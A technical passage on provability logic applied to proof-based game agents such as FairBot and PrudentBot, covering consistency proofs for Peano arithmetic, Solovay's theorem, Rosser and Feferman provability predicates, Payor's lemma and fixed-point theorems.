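The second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of ¬□⊥ in PA, and therefore in any system whose theorems are all theorems of PA. Chow (2018) points out in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that a system can prove some things PA cannot while lacking most of PA's induction axioms. The theorem therefore doesn't support the common inference that a consistency proof must use a system stronger than PA, and so must assume more than it establishes.

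The shortest proof that PA is consistent is that its axioms are all true of the ordinary whole numbers and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem is true. "0 = 1" is false, so it is not a theorem. This argument also shows that PA is sound. One can easily formalise it in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and much weaker axioms are enough. PA cannot express it, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences.

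The argument assumes that every formula of arithmetic expresses a definite property, which each number either has or lacks. Some formulas contain long alternations of quantifiers, such as "for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d", and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a claim holds. Chow notes that assuming these properties are definite goes beyond what is needed to define PA, since the definition requires only that finite strings of symbols can be arbitrarily long.

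Gentzen's proof uses a principle about descending sequences in place of truth. Chow explains it using nested lists. A list is a finite row of lists, possibly empty. Lists are ordered as in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ or, if one runs out first, with the shorter list first. In this notation, an ordinal is a list whose entries are themselves ordinals and never increase from left to right. The lists [], [[]] and [[], []] stand for 0, 1 and 2. The list [[[]]] comes after every row of empty lists and stands for the first infinite ordinal, ω. These lists represent exactly the ordinals below ε₀.

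The principle is that if a program outputs an endless, never-increasing sequence of these ordinals, the sequence eventually stops changing. For example, a sequence that starts at ω can drop to a row of a million empty lists, but it can then drop at most a million more times. Deeper nesting allows longer descents, but never endless ones. PA can prove the principle for each fixed depth of nesting, but not for all depths at once.

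The consistency proof applies the principle to a game played on a board that holds finitely many sentences. The player wins when the board contains a true statement about particular numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 4. If the player points to "A or B", or to "there is an x such that…", the player adds one part or one instance of it to the board. If the player points to "A and B", or to "for every x…", an adversary chooses a part or instance to replace it. Gentzen showed how to turn any PA proof into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves. No strategy wins from "0 = 1", so PA does not prove it. The proof uses ordinals to keep track of the game and the principle to guarantee that play ends. Logicians have checked that every other step works in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a system that makes no reference to infinite sets.

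Gentzen's strategies also establish Σ1-soundness. "This program halts" can be rewritten as "there are numbers that solve this equation", and the adversary has no moves on a board that starts with such a sentence. If PA proves the sentence, following the winning strategy produces the numbers, so the program does halt. Someone who accepts Gentzen's principle therefore has the premise that FairBot needs against programs, without deciding whether more complicated sentences have definite truth values.

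### The doubts of Voevodsky and Nelson

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might find an inconsistency in PA. Chow reports his objections to both proofs of PA's consistency. He objected to the argument from truth on the grounds that properties expressible in arithmetic can be uncomputable. If PA proved both P and its negation, there might be no way to check which one held of the numbers, and perhaps P would have no definite meaning. He objected to Gentzen's proof on the grounds that the only justification for its induction principle was that it seemed self-evident, although Gödel's theorem shows that the usual forms of induction cannot prove it.

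Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician, doubted PRA too. His posthumous *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015) distinguishes numerals from other expressions for numbers. A numeral is a 0 preceded by some number of successor symbols, as in SSS0. If a property holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, one can prove that it holds of a given numeral by taking one step for each S. But an exponential tower of six 2s, which takes only eleven symbols in his notation, is far too large to write out as a numeral. The usual justification for applying induction to it is that its defining equations reduce it to a numeral after enough steps. Nelson replied that this is circular, because one can express that number of steps only with more expressions of the same kind.

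Nelson also tried to prove that PA is inconsistent. Baez (2011), in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, announced the claim on 27 September and called it "a long shot". Commenting on that post, Terence Tao identified an error in the proof, which Daniel Tausk also found independently. Nelson had used Chaitin's theorem, which concerns the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Under the theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above ℓ if the theory's own complexity is less than ℓ. Tao objected that this last condition fails, and Nelson (2011) quoted the objection to a logicians' mailing list in *inconsistency of P*. Nelson needed the theorem to apply to a long succession of theories with a single ℓ. The blog post *what if peano is inconsistent* (2011) gives their number as 2^(ℓ+1), but only 2^(ℓ+1) − 1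 programs have ℓ bits or fewer, so the theories cannot all have complexity below ℓ.

Nelson withdrew the claim on 1 October and wrote that "the consistency of P remains an open problem" (P is PA). In *inconsistency of P*, Raatikainen (2011) doubted that Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, though he did not defend the proof. Nelson tried again in 2013 with a more detailed plan, set out in *Elements* (Nelson 2015), in which a system refutes a series of statements one after another. In an afterword to the posthumous papers, Sam Buss and Tao accept the first refutation, but the later ones seem to require assuming that the system is consistent, which it cannot prove.

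Chow replies to Voevodsky that Gentzen gave an inductive argument for his principle and did not call it self-evident. Robertson and Seymour used a far stronger induction to prove the Graph Minor Theorem, and apparently no one has rejected the theorem for that reason. If Voevodsky would accept only a consistency proof that uses a strictly weaker system, then Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof for any comparable system, so his objection gives no special reason to suspect PA.

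Rejecting these proofs also means giving up a good deal of ordinary mathematics. Harvey Friedman announced a proof that if PA is inconsistent, then so is a weak base system combined with a standard principle of analysis. The principle states that every bounded infinite sequence of rational numbers has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. Friedman had not formally published the proof when Chow wrote. Someone with Nelson's doubts could reject the principle too, and no mathematical argument would force them to accept it. But they would then have trouble accepting the agents themselves, since the theorems about FairBot concern a search through all proofs, however long.

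The soundness of PA is therefore a much safer premise than the assumption that each player has the other's true source code. A designer who still doubts it can use a weaker proof system. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (Visser and Zoethout, 2018) uses a base system that has induction only for Σ1 formulas, and it already satisfies the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem. PA proves this system consistent. FairBots that used it would still cooperate with each other, but they would find proofs about fewer opponents.

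### Why soundness carries over to every PA+n

PrudentBot also relies on PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and its variants rely on PA+n for larger n. If PA is sound, it is consistent, so the added axiom is true and PA+1 is sound too. The same reasoning then shows that PA+2 is sound, and so on for every n. Someone who accepts that PA is sound can therefore accept that every PA+n is sound, as is PA+ω, the system that combines them all. Barasz and colleagues mention that no PA+n can decide whether PA+ω is consistent, so an agent could make its action depend on that statement.

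Consistency alone does not carry over in this way: PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but the next level above it is not.

If PA is Σ1-sound, then PA+n is consistent for every n. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes its extra axiom, that is, when PA proves □⊥. So "PA+1 is inconsistent" can be written as □□⊥, and in general "PA+n is inconsistent" is □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. Suppose this sentence is true for some n. Then PA proves □ⁿ⊥. This is a Σ1 sentence, since it is true exactly when a search for a certain proof succeeds, so if PA is Σ1-sound, it is true. Repeating this step removes one box at a time until PA proves ⊥, which is impossible if PA is Σ1-sound.

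### How the tower enters the calculation of moves

Barasz and colleagues prove that when two modal agents meet, each move is equivalent to a GL formula with no propositional letters. In GL, every such formula reduces to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, using "and", "or" and "not". For PrudentBot against CooperateBot, the definition gives

PB(CB) ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥).

The first part is a theorem, and ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, so the whole formula reduces to □□⊥. The table gives the results for this move and four others. The slow FairBot in the last row cooperates if PA+1 is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.

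| Agent and opponent | The agent cooperates if and only if | Calculated move |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against its copy | ⊤ | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | defect |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ (PA+1 is inconsistent) | defect |
| Slow FairBot against CooperateBot | ¬□□⊥ (PA+1 is consistent) | cooperate |

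The last column requires counting every sentence □ⁿ⊥ as false, which assumes that every PA+n is consistent. This assumption goes beyond GL, which proves none of the sentences ¬□ⁿ⊥. Only the first row doesn't need it. The last row shows that cooperation between modal agents can depend on consistency.

### Solovay's theorem and its premises

Solovay's theorem matches the theorems of GL with what PA can prove about provability. The easy direction is that PA proves every arithmetical instance of a theorem of GL. Pakhomov (2017) notes in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* that this follows immediately from Löb's theorem. The hard direction, called arithmetical completeness, is that if GL does not prove a formula, some replacement of its letters gives a sentence that PA does not prove.

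GL does not prove the formula ◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)), where ◇ means "PA does not refute". The formula states that if PA refutes neither v nor u, it does not refute the two together. Pakhomov chooses arithmetic sentences for v and u that make the formula unprovable in PA. The sentence v states that PA proves a contradiction and that one can take the logarithm of the code number of the shortest such proof an even number of times before reaching zero. The sentence u states the same with "odd" in place of "even". PA refutes v ∧ u, but it cannot prove that it refutes at least one of v and u.

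Solovay's method starts from a finite tree that shows why GL does not prove the formula. He defined a function that starts at the root and moves up to a neighbouring node only when it finds a proof that it will not settle at that node. Because the tree is finite, the function must settle somewhere. If it settled above the root, the system would have proved a false statement about where the function settles. In a sound system the function therefore never leaves the root, but the system cannot prove this. Solovay used the statements "the function settles at this node" to build the replacements for the formula's letters.

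Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, replace the usual tree with one taken from a failed search for a GL proof. They treat the search as a game between a verifier and a refuter, in which a winning strategy for the refuter provides the finite tree. Their paper is also useful as a checklist, because it states what the theorem requires of a theory T and its provability predicate:

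- T is consistent and extends elementary arithmetic, which has exponentiation and induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded.
- T has a coding of formulas that supports the diagonal lemma for several sentences at once, and a bounded formula that recognises when one sentence is the negation of another.
- The predicate has the form "there is a proof of x", and satisfies D1 and D2.
- T proves S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S, which includes D3 as a special case.
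- Each proof proves only one sentence. A small change to the definition of "proof" ensures this.
- T is sound, and the predicate holds only of sentences that T really proves.

Becker and Sierra Miranda note that the soundness requirements can be replaced with two weaker ones, that T is Σ1-sound and that T proves none of the sentences □ⁿ⊥, where □ now means provability in T. For the usual provability predicate, the second follows from the first by the box-removing argument above. The theorem needs slightly less than Σ1-soundness, since GL is the provability logic of any extension of PA that proves none of these sentences.

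The system T, formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, is consistent if PA is, but it is not sound. T proves its own inconsistency (□⊥, where □ means provability in T), and so it proves □A for every A. Its provability logic is GL with □⊥ as an extra axiom, which makes every boxed formula a theorem. An analyst who used this logic to predict the behavior of a FairBot that searches for proofs in T would conclude that it cooperates with DefectBot. If PA is consistent, FairBot actually defects, because T contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

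Visser and Zoethout note that the theorem holds for Σ1-sound systems based on classical logic, from elementary arithmetic to ZFC. It does not carry over to Heyting arithmetic, which has PA's axioms but not the law of excluded middle. The provability logic of Heyting arithmetic includes principles that PA's does not, and when Visser and Zoethout wrote, nobody had determined exactly what that logic is.

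The proofs of cooperation use only the easy direction. Barasz and colleagues derive a formula in GL and conclude that PA proves the corresponding statement about the agents. That step requires the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem, but not Σ1-soundness, so it works even in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". The hard direction, Solovay's theorem, is needed for arguments that start from a formula GL does not prove. For example, if a proposed law about all opponents is not a theorem of GL, Solovay's theorem implies that PA fails to prove some arithmetical instance of it.

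## Does the formula for “provable” behave as the proof needs?

In the theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot, □ stands for the formula "some number codes a PA proof of x", and the proofs use only three facts about it, D1, D2 and D3. Anyone who builds such an agent has to write a search procedure, and the formula describing that procedure may differ slightly from the standard one. The difference can matter even if both formulas are true of exactly the same sentences, because D1 to D3 concern what PA can prove about a formula, and PA may be unable to prove that the two formulas agree.

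### Rosser's predicate

J. Barkley Rosser introduced the best-known example in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A sentence A is Rosser-provable, written □ᴿA, if some number codes a proof of A and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If PA is consistent, it never proves both A and ¬A, so the second condition holds for every theorem and the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the theorems of PA.

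□ᴿ also satisfies D1. Suppose PA proves A, and n codes the proof. Since PA is consistent, no number below n codes a proof of ¬A. PA proves this for each of those numbers, so it proves □ᴿA.

The same kind of check lets PA prove ¬□ᴿ⊥, its own consistency in Rosser's sense. Take ⊥ to be "0 = 1", and let k code a PA proof of "0 ≠ 1". A Rosser proof of "0 = 1" would need a code no larger than k. There are only finitely many such numbers, and PA proves of each that it does not code a proof of "0 = 1". *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) notes that this holds for every Rosser predicate.

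Löb's theorem fails for □ᴿ, because PA proves □ᴿ⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥. The diagonal lemma and D1 both hold, so every Rosser predicate must violate D2 or D3. Which one it violates depends on how the coding orders proofs. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* reports that Bernardi and Montagna constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy D2, as did Arai, who also constructed one that satisfies D3.

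If PA is inconsistent, every sentence has a proof, and D2 can fail. The proofs of A → B and of A might come before the proofs of their negations, while the proof of ¬B comes before the proof of B. Then A → B and A would be Rosser-provable, but B would not. This never happens if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, so PA can prove D2 only if the order of proofs excludes such cases.

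### Feferman's axioms

In 1960 Solomon Feferman obtained a similar result by changing the description of the axioms but not the definition of a proof. His formula takes PA's axioms in the order of their codes and admits each one only if it and all the axioms before it are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, every axiom passes this test, so the resulting predicate, □ᶠ, is again true of exactly the theorems of PA.

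D1 holds because a proof uses finitely many axioms, and PA can prove that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent. D2 holds because one can still join two proofs. But PA also proves ¬□ᶠ⊥. If the axioms are consistent, no contradiction follows from them. If they are not, the first axiom inconsistent with its predecessors fails the test, as do all later ones, and the axioms that pass are consistent. PA can carry out this argument without proving which case holds.

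So D3 must fail. The usual proof of D3 depends on PA being able to verify any successful finite search, but Feferman's test requires certain axioms to be consistent, which no finite search can confirm. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that the standard consistency statement and Feferman's are not equivalent.

For the same reason, no program can carry out Feferman's test, so his predicate is a risk mainly for someone who models an agent with an unusual description of its axioms. Rosser's predicate is easy to program, and a designer could adopt it without noticing.

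### An agent that acts on the first proof it finds

FairBot searches forever when it meets DefectBot. A natural fix is a program that goes through PA proofs in order until it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it or a proof that the opponent defects, and then makes the same move. This first-proof agent cooperates with X exactly when □ᴿ holds of "X cooperates with the agent". If PA is consistent, the two proofs can't both exist, so the agent, like FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent does.

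An advantage of the repair is that the first-proof agent would pass PrudentBot's test even in PA. PrudentBot has to test FairBot in PA+1, because "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The first-proof agent soon finds a proof that DefectBot defects, and stops. PA can reproduce that finite run, so PA proves that the agent defects against DefectBot.

The disadvantage appears when the agent meets its own copy. Let S be the sentence "the first-proof agent cooperates with its copy". PA proves S ↔ □ᴿS. Löb's theorem would give S if the box were the ordinary one, but with Rosser's box the equivalence does not determine whether the agent cooperates, because ⊤ and ⊥ both satisfy it. PA proves ⊤ ↔ □ᴿ⊤ by D1, and it proves ⊥ ↔ □ᴿ⊥ because it proves ¬□ᴿ⊥.

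The outcome can depend on the order of the search, and a pair of examples shows how. Suppose that the agent reads from a list of theorems that a machine extracts from the list of all PA proofs, and stops when S or ¬S appears. The designer adds one of these instructions to the machine (by the recursion theorem, the instruction can mention S even though S describes the program):

- *S first.* If ¬S is about to appear and S has not appeared yet, put S on the list just before it.
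- *¬S first.* If S is about to appear and ¬S has not appeared yet, put ¬S on the list just before it.

With the "S first" instruction, S appears on the list if PA proves it, and ¬S cannot appear before S. PA can prove this from the program's code, so PA proves □S → S, where □ is the ordinary formula for "provable". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and the agent cooperates with its copy.

With the "¬S first" instruction, S can never appear before ¬S. PA can prove this, so it proves ¬□ᴿS and therefore ¬S. The agent finds ¬S on the list and defects against its copy.

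If PA is consistent, neither machine ever carries out its extra instruction, because ¬S is not a theorem in the first case and S is not a theorem in the second. Both machines therefore produce the ordinary list of PA's theorems, in the same order. The agents differ only in what they would do if PA were inconsistent, but PA cannot rule out that case, so the instruction affects what PA can prove about them.

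Georg Kreisel answered Henkin's question in 1953 with a similar pair of formulas for provability, one whose Henkin sentence is provable and one whose Henkin sentence is refutable. *Rosser sentences*, a 1979 paper by David Guaspari and Robert Solovay, is the classic study of how related sentences depend on the order of proofs. For a first-proof agent without any special instruction, S may also be undecidable, and then both copies search forever. An author who claims that such agents cooperate needs to specify the order of proofs and prove that they cooperate under it.

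### Which rules can a provability predicate obey?

*Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) surveys the logics that different formulas for "provable" can produce. A predicate's provability logic is the set of modal formulas that the system proves whichever arithmetical sentences replace the letters. A predicate realises a logic if that logic is exactly its provability logic. The table gives the main cases, and every logic in it includes classical propositional logic.

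| Logic | Rules for □ | What realises it |
|---|---|---|
| N | D1 | a provability predicate with no further general rules |
| NP, NP4 | D1 and ¬□⊥; NP4 adds D3 | new predicates from the 2025 paper |
| ND, ND4 | D1 and ¬(□A ∧ □¬A); ND4 adds D3 | new Σ1 predicates, built with Rosser's method |
| K | D1 and D2 | predicates of Feferman's kind, and also some Σ1 predicates |
| KD | D1, D2 and ¬□⊥ | Rosser predicates that satisfy D2 |
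| K4 | D1, D2 and D3 | nothing, because the diagonal lemma adds Löb's theorem |
| GL | D1, D2 and Löb's axiom | the standard predicate, if the system is Σ1-sound |

The new results concern NP, ND, NP4 and ND4. The construction for ND and ND4 uses an instruction that never takes effect, much like the two machines above. One function lists the system's theorems in the usual way. A second function checks for an event that can occur only if the system is inconsistent. If the event occurs, the first function switches to a procedure that arranges the remaining sentences to imitate a finite countermodel from the modal logic. The system is consistent, so the switch never happens, but the system cannot prove that it never happens. What would happen after the switch therefore determines which general rules the system can prove for the predicate. The construction assumes only that the system is consistent,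 whereas Solovay's theorem for the standard predicate needs nearly Σ1-soundness.

In ND4, the predicate is true of exactly the provable sentences but still treats some equivalent sentences differently. It satisfies D3, and for each sentence A the system proves that A and ¬A are not both provable. By a theorem that Kogure and Kurahashi cite, for any such predicate there are sentences A and B where the system proves A ↔ B but not □A ↔ □B. In ND4, one cannot even replace □¬¬A with □A.

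Calculations about modal agents constantly replace statements with equivalent ones. They also assume that an agent responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. With an ND4 predicate, two ways of writing "the opponent cooperates" could lead to different results. A reader who sees D1 and D3 in a paper's premises therefore still has to look for D2, or at least for a rule that permits replacing equivalents.

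Some combinations of conditions are still open. For example, *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) asks whether the system can prove the consistency statement ¬□⊥ when □ is a Σ1 predicate that treats equivalent sentences alike and the system proves S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S.

### How much depends on the coding?

Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, reports Albert Visser's list of three choices that a formal consistency statement depends on: the proof system, the numbering of expressions, and the formula that represents the axioms. Feferman's construction relies on the choice of formula for the axioms, but the choice of numbering can be just as disruptive.

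If the theorems of PA have even code numbers and all other expressions have odd ones, then "x is even" is true of exactly the codes of theorems. This formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3, because PA can calculate whether any given number is even. PA also proves that the code of "0 = 1" is odd, and hence that "0 = 1" is not a theorem. The second incompleteness theorem fails under this coding because the diagonal lemma fails, since no sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code is odd. D1 to D3 are therefore not enough to prove the second incompleteness theorem without the diagonal lemma.

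No machine could compute this numbering, since that would require deciding which sentences are theorems. Grabmayr also describes less artificial examples. In one, a machine can compute the codes of compound formulas for most logical operations, but not for negation. It then cannot compute the result of a substitution in a complex formula, which the proof of the diagonal lemma requires. He argues that an acceptable numbering must be computable, and proves that the second incompleteness theorem holds for all such numberings. A program that reads its opponent's source code already has to translate it into numbers mechanically, so deviant numberings pose little threat to theorems about agents.

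Researchers agree less about what makes a formula express provability at all. Grabmayr takes three criteria from the work of Volker Halbach and Albert Visser: that the system proves that the formula holds of the right sentences, that the formula satisfies principles such as D1 to D3, or that its structure resembles the informal definition. Rosser's predicate meets the first criterion and fails the second. Grabmayr treats D1 to D3 as necessary, but Michael Detlefsen has argued that they are not. We can prove a theorem about an agent without settling this dispute. If the proof uses D3, the formula that describes the agent's search must satisfy D3, even if a formula that doesn't satisfy it could also express provability.

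### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) argues that the sentence ¬□⊥ is a poor formulation of consistency. This sentence means that no number codes a proof of "0 = 1". But PA has nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in some of these models an extra number counts as the code of such a proof. A real proof is finite and always has an ordinary number as its code, so the paper replaces the sentence with an infinite series: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

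PA proves each member of the series by calculation. Artemov also requires a program that produces a proof of the nth member for any n, together with a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. He calls the program a selector and the pair a selector proof. PA+ω, the union of all the systems PA+n, gives a simple example. Any proof in PA+ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some PA+n. The consistency of PA+n is an axiom of PA+ω, so the proof cannot end in "0 = 1". PA+ω can formalise this method, although it cannot prove the single sentence that expresses its own consistency.

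For PA, the selector calculates how complex the formulas in a given proof are. PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all formulas at once. The selector uses the definition for the relevant level to show that each line of the proof is true and that "0 = 1" is false.

In a mailing-list post also titled *Provability of Consistency*, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck (2019) objected that this only restates the familiar fact that every PA proof belongs to a fragment with limited induction, and that PA proves each such fragment consistent. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, also thought logicians had long known this kind of result, and recalled that Detlefsen had once used Rosser predicates to argue for the same conclusion.

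Heck also raised a stronger objection, in a message that Artemov (2019) quotes in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. A weak fragment of PA can prove, for any theory T containing basic arithmetic, that T proves every member of its own consistency series. If T is inconsistent, T proves everything. If T is consistent, no n codes a proof of a contradiction, and T can check this for each n. The argument works even when T is PA plus the axiom "0 = 1". Artemov replied that Heck had misread his proposal. In his 2026 paper, Artemov describes a selector based on the same argument and rejects it, because a selector must come from a genuine informal proof that the theory is consistent. This requirement means that the formal part of the proof cannot show consistency by itself.

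Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W if and only if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". That conditional is trivial when W is PA, but PA cannot prove it when W is PA+1, assuming that PA+1 is consistent. So an agent confined to PA cannot use selector proofs to certify that PA+1, the system in which PrudentBot runs its test, is consistent.

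Artemov writes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI, but the result does not change the unprovability results about FairBot and PrudentBot. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would need to prove that FairBot's whole search fails. A selector only gives, for each n, a proof that the search fails at step n.

### Cooperation from fewer premises

An agent that cannot rely on all three conditions may still be able to cooperate if its rule leads to a proof that uses fewer of them. The forum post *Löb's Lemma* isolates the step in the proof of Löb's theorem that needs D3: for any P, if ψ is equivalent to □ψ → P, then □ψ is equivalent to □P. Heck's *The Derivability Conditions, Again* (2012) shows that the same step leads to Löb's theorem or, if P is a contradiction, directly to the second incompleteness theorem.

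Payor's lemma, which infers x from □(□x → x) → x, needs only D1 and D2, not this step. This makes no difference to what agents do with the standard predicate, but it does with a Rosser predicate that satisfies D2. An agent whose cooperation with its copy satisfies x ↔ □ᴿx may cooperate or defect, as the first-proof agent shows. If its cooperation instead satisfies x ↔ □ᴿ(□ᴿx → x), Payor's lemma applies and the agent cooperates.

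James Payor has proposed several rules for agents that cooperate without directly using Löb's theorem. Let A and B be the sentences "Alice cooperates" and "Bob cooperates". In his first version, Alice cooperates if she can prove A → B, and Bob cooperates if he can prove A. The proof needs PA to establish A → □A, which follows from D3 because Alice cooperates only when she has found a proof. Payor saw it as a flaw that this rule depends on Alice never cooperating for reasons Bob cannot verify.

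His second version avoids the flaw. Alice cooperates if she can prove □A → B, and Bob's rule is still B ↔ □A. PA proves □A → B from Bob's rule. By D1 it proves □(□A → B), which is Alice's condition, so it proves A. By D1 again it proves □A, and therefore B. This proof uses neither D2 nor D3, so it works for any Rosser predicate, whatever the order of proofs.

If Bob adopts Alice's rule, the proof also needs D2. Applying D1 and D2 to the tautology A → (□B → A) gives □A → □(□B → A). The right-hand side is Bob's condition, so PA proves □A → B. By D1, PA then proves Alice's condition, and therefore A. The same argument with the names exchanged gives B.

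With a third member, Carol, each agent cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation implies the cooperation of the other two. Payor sketched an induction that removes one agent at a time, and it works if D3 holds. D1 and D2 alone are not enough, as a model with three points in a circle shows. Point 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1, and □P means "P is true at the next point". This reading satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. The following assignment satisfies all three agents' rules at every point.

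| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Bob | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Carol | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

D1 and D2 are not enough to prove that all three cooperate, because such a proof would mean that all three cooperate at every point, and somebody defects at each one. A larger group can do without D3 in two ways. Its members can all use the condition in Payor's lemma, with x standing for "everyone cooperates", which requires D1 and D2. Or they can all follow a shared process that activates if it can prove that its own provable activation would make everyone cooperate. The second way needs only D1, but Payor warned that the process can be manipulated if nobody reliably checks it.

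Payor later doubted how far his constructions avoid Löb's theorem. He noticed that their mechanism resembles the theorem's proof and that he could use the same method to prove the theorem. His doubt is justified for PA's standard provability predicate. D3 lets PA prove that Alice's condition, □(□A → B), is equivalent to FairBot's condition, □B, so Alice is a FairBot with a differently written rule. Payor's proofs still rest on fewer premises, which matters when the formula for "provable" does not satisfy D2 or D3.

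## Does the fixed point exist, is it the only one, and can it be computed?

An agent whose rule mentions its own action has to satisfy an equation, whose solutions logicians call fixed points. The first-proof agent's equation has more than one solution, so the equation does not determine the agent's move. For any such agent, a reader needs to know whether a solution exists, whether it is the only one, and whether a program could find it, and a proof that answers one question may leave the others open.

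### Modal agents

The modal fixed point theorem states that if every p in a GL formula φ(p) is inside a box, then φ has a fixed point, meaning a formula ψ that does not contain p and for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). A second theorem states that any two fixed points of such a φ are provably equivalent. Barasz and colleagues take both theorems from a 1996 survey by Per Lindström. The proof of existence is constructive, so a program can compute ψ from φ.

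| Equation | Is p inside a box? | Solutions, up to provable equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | yes | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | yes | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | yes | □⊥ |
| p ↔ p | no | every sentence |
| p ↔ ¬p | no | none |

The box makes the solution unique, by Löb's theorem. Suppose p and q both solve the equation. If PA proves p ↔ q, then p and q are interchangeable inside any box, so φ(p) and φ(q) are equivalent, and therefore so are p and q. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p ↔ q. The argument uses D1, D2 and D3, so uniqueness can fail for a predicate that violates one of them, as it does for Rosser's predicate.

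When two modal agents X and Y meet, each has an equation that mentions the other's move. Substituting Y's equation into X's gives one equation for X(Y), plus some terms for matches against simpler agents, which have to be solved first. The theorem supplies a formula that satisfies this equation. X(Y), a sentence about a particular program, also satisfies it, but could be a different solution if the solution weren't unique. Because it is unique, PA proves that X(Y) is equivalent to the formula, so the calculation gives X's actual move against Y, however X's code is written.

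Barasz and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, whose players respond to each other's outputs instead of to proofs. The equations for such players often have several solutions or none. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins otherwise. Let A be "the matcher plays heads" and B "the mismatcher plays heads". If each player could predict the other perfectly, then A ↔ B and B ↔ ¬A, so A ↔ ¬A, which is a contradiction. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use this game to show that two deterministic programs cannot always predict each other, even with unlimited computing power.

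Proof-based players avoid the contradiction only because one of them fails to predict the other. Suppose the matcher plays heads if PA proves that the mismatcher does (A ↔ □B), and the mismatcher plays heads unless PA proves that the matcher does (B ↔ ¬□A). The only solution is A ↔ □⊥ and B ↔ ¬□□⊥. If PA is Σ1-sound, the matcher plays tails and the mismatcher plays heads. The mismatcher wins because B is true but PA cannot prove it.

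The result depends on what each player does when it finds no proof. If the mismatcher instead plays heads only when PA proves that the matcher plays tails, both play tails and the matcher wins. So the fixed point theorem guarantees a definite outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that either player has chosen well.

### A machine that asks about itself

Classical game theory solves Matching Pennies by having each player flip a fair coin. Randomization also makes equations like p ↔ ¬p solvable. Suppose a machine can ask an oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above one half and "no" if it is below. If it is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

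Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The copying machine outputs 1 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no", so it outputs 1 with probability q. The reversing machine does the opposite, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. The table shows which values of q satisfy the oracle's rule.

| Value of q | Copying machine | Reversing machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | outputs 1 with probability 0, so "no" is correct: a solution | outputs 1 with probability 1, so q should be 1 |
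| between 0 and 1/2 | probability is below 1/2, so q should be 0 | probability is above 1/2, so q should be 1 |
| 1/2 | probability is exactly 1/2, so any q is allowed: a solution | probability is exactly 1/2, so any q is allowed: a solution |
| between 1/2 and 1 | probability is above 1/2, so q should be 1 | probability is below 1/2, so q should be 0 |
| 1 | outputs 1 with probability 1, so "yes" is correct: a solution | outputs 1 with probability 0, so q should be 0 |

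The copying machine thus has three solutions (0, 1/2 and 1), and the reversing machine has one (1/2). The two machines are the probabilistic versions of p ↔ p and p ↔ ¬p, respectively.

### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

The example was easy to solve by hand because it had only one unknown. For systems of many such equations, researchers use general theorems to prove that a solution exists without finding it.

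Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from a non-empty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point, a point that the map sends to itself. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. When the set is the numbers from 0 to 1, the map's graph is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input.

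None of the conditions can simply be dropped:

- *Compact.* Halving each number strictly between 0 and 1 leaves none of them where it was. The only candidate, 0, is outside the set.
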